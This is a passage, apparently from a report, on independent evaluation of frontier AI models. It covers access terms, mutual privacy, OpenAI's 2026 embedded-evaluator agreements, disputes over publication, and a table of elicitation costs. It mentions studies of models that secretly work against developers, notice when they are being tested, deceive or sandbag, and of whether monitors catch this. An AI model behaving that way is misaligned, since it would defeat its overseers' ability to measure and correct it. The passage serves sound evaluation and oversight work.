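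Giving evaluators access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, negotiate terms and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release. A 20-day evaluation may delay that release. If the developer keeps improving the model during the evaluation, the evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get, as happened with GPT-4.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems. A controlled interface can let an evaluator experiment on the activations, or train the model, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can issue accounts that expire, record how they are used and limit each evaluator to the information needed for the task. A single liaison and standard contract terms would save both sides time.

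The remedies have limits. A controlled interface doesn't stop someone from working out the architecture from log-probabilities, so the developer has to decide which outputs to return. A nondisclosure agreement may discourage leaks but can also keep a troubling result from the public. On-site work protects sensitive records better, but it depends on the developer handing them over. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

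Privacy-preserving tools might eventually reduce the need for trust. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer where a program can run without the machine's operator seeing the data. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove a statement, for instance that a score came from a particular model, without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at once, and fine-tuning a frontier model inside one would be much harder than checking a single score.

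### What evaluators need to keep private

Evaluators, like developers, have information to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the training data of its next model and make that model's score much less informative. Questions about weapons or attacks on computer networks can also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues argue that work on secure access has mostly protected developers and neglected evaluators.

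They describe the conflict with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> are the same things with the roles reversed. A *mutual* privacy problem exists when

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

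so that each side needs something the other wants to protect. For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, while the developer wants to know what the evaluator is going to do with it.

Ordinary prompting exposes the test questions to the developer, because they pass through its servers. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private one. Fine-tuning exposes more, because the demonstrations include the answers. An evaluator might protect only the final test and accept that the developer will see the training exercises.

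OpenAI has offered some assessors *zero data retention*, meaning it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Evaluators still have to trust OpenAI to do this. A 2026 pilot by Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went further. MINT Research reports that, according to Google's researchers, the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which they expect to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. An evaluator fine-tuning a model would need the same guarantee for the training demonstrations.

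Evaluators also need to know which model they are testing. A developer could in theory submit a cautious version for evaluation and sell a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders check that the version tested is the version sold without learning how the model works.

### Deeper access in 2026

Developers have become more willing to switch off safeguards for outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving cybersecurity and biology testers GPT-5 with and without its safety measures. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

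Evaluators have asked for more access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for behaviour such as deception are becoming less reliable because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements for *embedded evaluators*, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the evaluators might receive, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and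 conversations with staff.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to terms quoted by the blogger Zvi. They will examine whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers and whether strong tests bring out such behaviour. They will also examine whether models have tried it during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and study the rewards and reasoning from RL runs.

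METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. It can choose its priorities within that run and design its own elicitation experiments. OpenAI and METR are still discussing a second project, on whether the company's monitors catch such behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.

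Goodfire will use its software to analyse the internals of models during training. This may be one of the first times that outsiders have used white-box methods on a closed frontier model. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the work is closer to consulting than to an independent evaluation.

The terms that Zvi quotes don't mention fine-tuning. Apollo and Transluce will get "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which could include fine-tuning, and METR's elicitation experiments might also involve it. But all four projects concern alignment and safeguards, and none is designed to measure the most a model could do in biology or cybersecurity. They could still help indirectly. For example, if Apollo found that training had rewarded models for deceiving their developers, evaluators would have more reason to suspect that low capability scores reflected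 sandbagging.

### Objections to the terms

Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise to give outside auditors access like an employee's. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the one METR proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access after Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

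Apollo has similar reservations. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, it says that a truly independent evaluation would need an employee's level of access, including to records that the developer might prefer to hide. Under the pilot, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

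Publication is the other main dispute. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but Apollo can then say that the evidence is missing and explain how much this weakens its conclusions. This is useful because readers will at least know where the gaps are. These terms also give Apollo more freedom than the standard contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, which treat all output from unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before an assessor publishes anything based on it.

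Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of the full text of reports.

Even when a developer has no formal veto, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, because there are no uniform rules on what a developer must provide.

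### Money and missing prices

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for its models, though some decline. The company says that payment never depends on the results, and it doesn't publish the amounts. The European code requires that independent evaluators not depend financially on the developer. A single fee probably wouldn't breach this requirement, but an organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet it.

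OpenAI also gave cost as a reason for asking METR and others to review its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b rather than repeat it. It explained that experiments on that scale take infrastructure and expertise that few outsiders have. This is a fair point about large RL runs, but it is much less convincing for SFT with an adapter, which costs very little once a developer hosts the model. Outsiders could do the SFT themselves and review the rest.

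The table compares the methods by which resource is hardest to get. Few of the costs are public, and most of the training prices are for open or older models. "Closed" and "open" refer to the model's weights.

| Method | Scarce resource | Access needed | Typical time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Skilled engineers | Black-box, preferably through an API | 17 to 500 hours per scaffold in Palisade's first contest | None for labour |
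| Expert red team | Specialists in the subject who can also prompt well, or work with someone who can | Black-box, preferably helpful-only | More than 150 hours over six months at Anthropic, seven weeks at RAND | None |
| Human trial | Participants and laboratory space | Black-box, with classifiers off | 39 four-hour sessions in the Boston trial | None |
| Helpful-only model | The developer's consent | Black-box | No training time for the evaluator | None |
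| SFT with a LoRA adapter | Good demonstrations | Grey-box if closed, public weights or a host if open | Minutes or hours to train, days or weeks to write demonstrations | $0.74 to $32 per million training tokens for three open models on Tinker |
| RL with a LoRA adapter | Tasks that software can score and the model sometimes solves | Grey-box if closed, public weights or a host if open | Hours for a small job, longer for tasks with many steps | $100 an hour for o4-mini on OpenAI's service, which may not have used LoRA |
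| Full fine-tuning by an expert team | Engineers, hardware and specialist data | The weights, or a developer willing to run the training | No standard time, though OpenAI allowed 14 business days for changes that reviewers proposed | None, though OpenAI assumed an adversary with a seven-figure computing budget |
| Reading or editing activations | Interpretability researchers and examples of honest answers | White-box | No published time for a capability test of a closed frontier model | None |
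| Embedded evaluation | The developer's trust and staff time | Whatever the contract allows | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | None |
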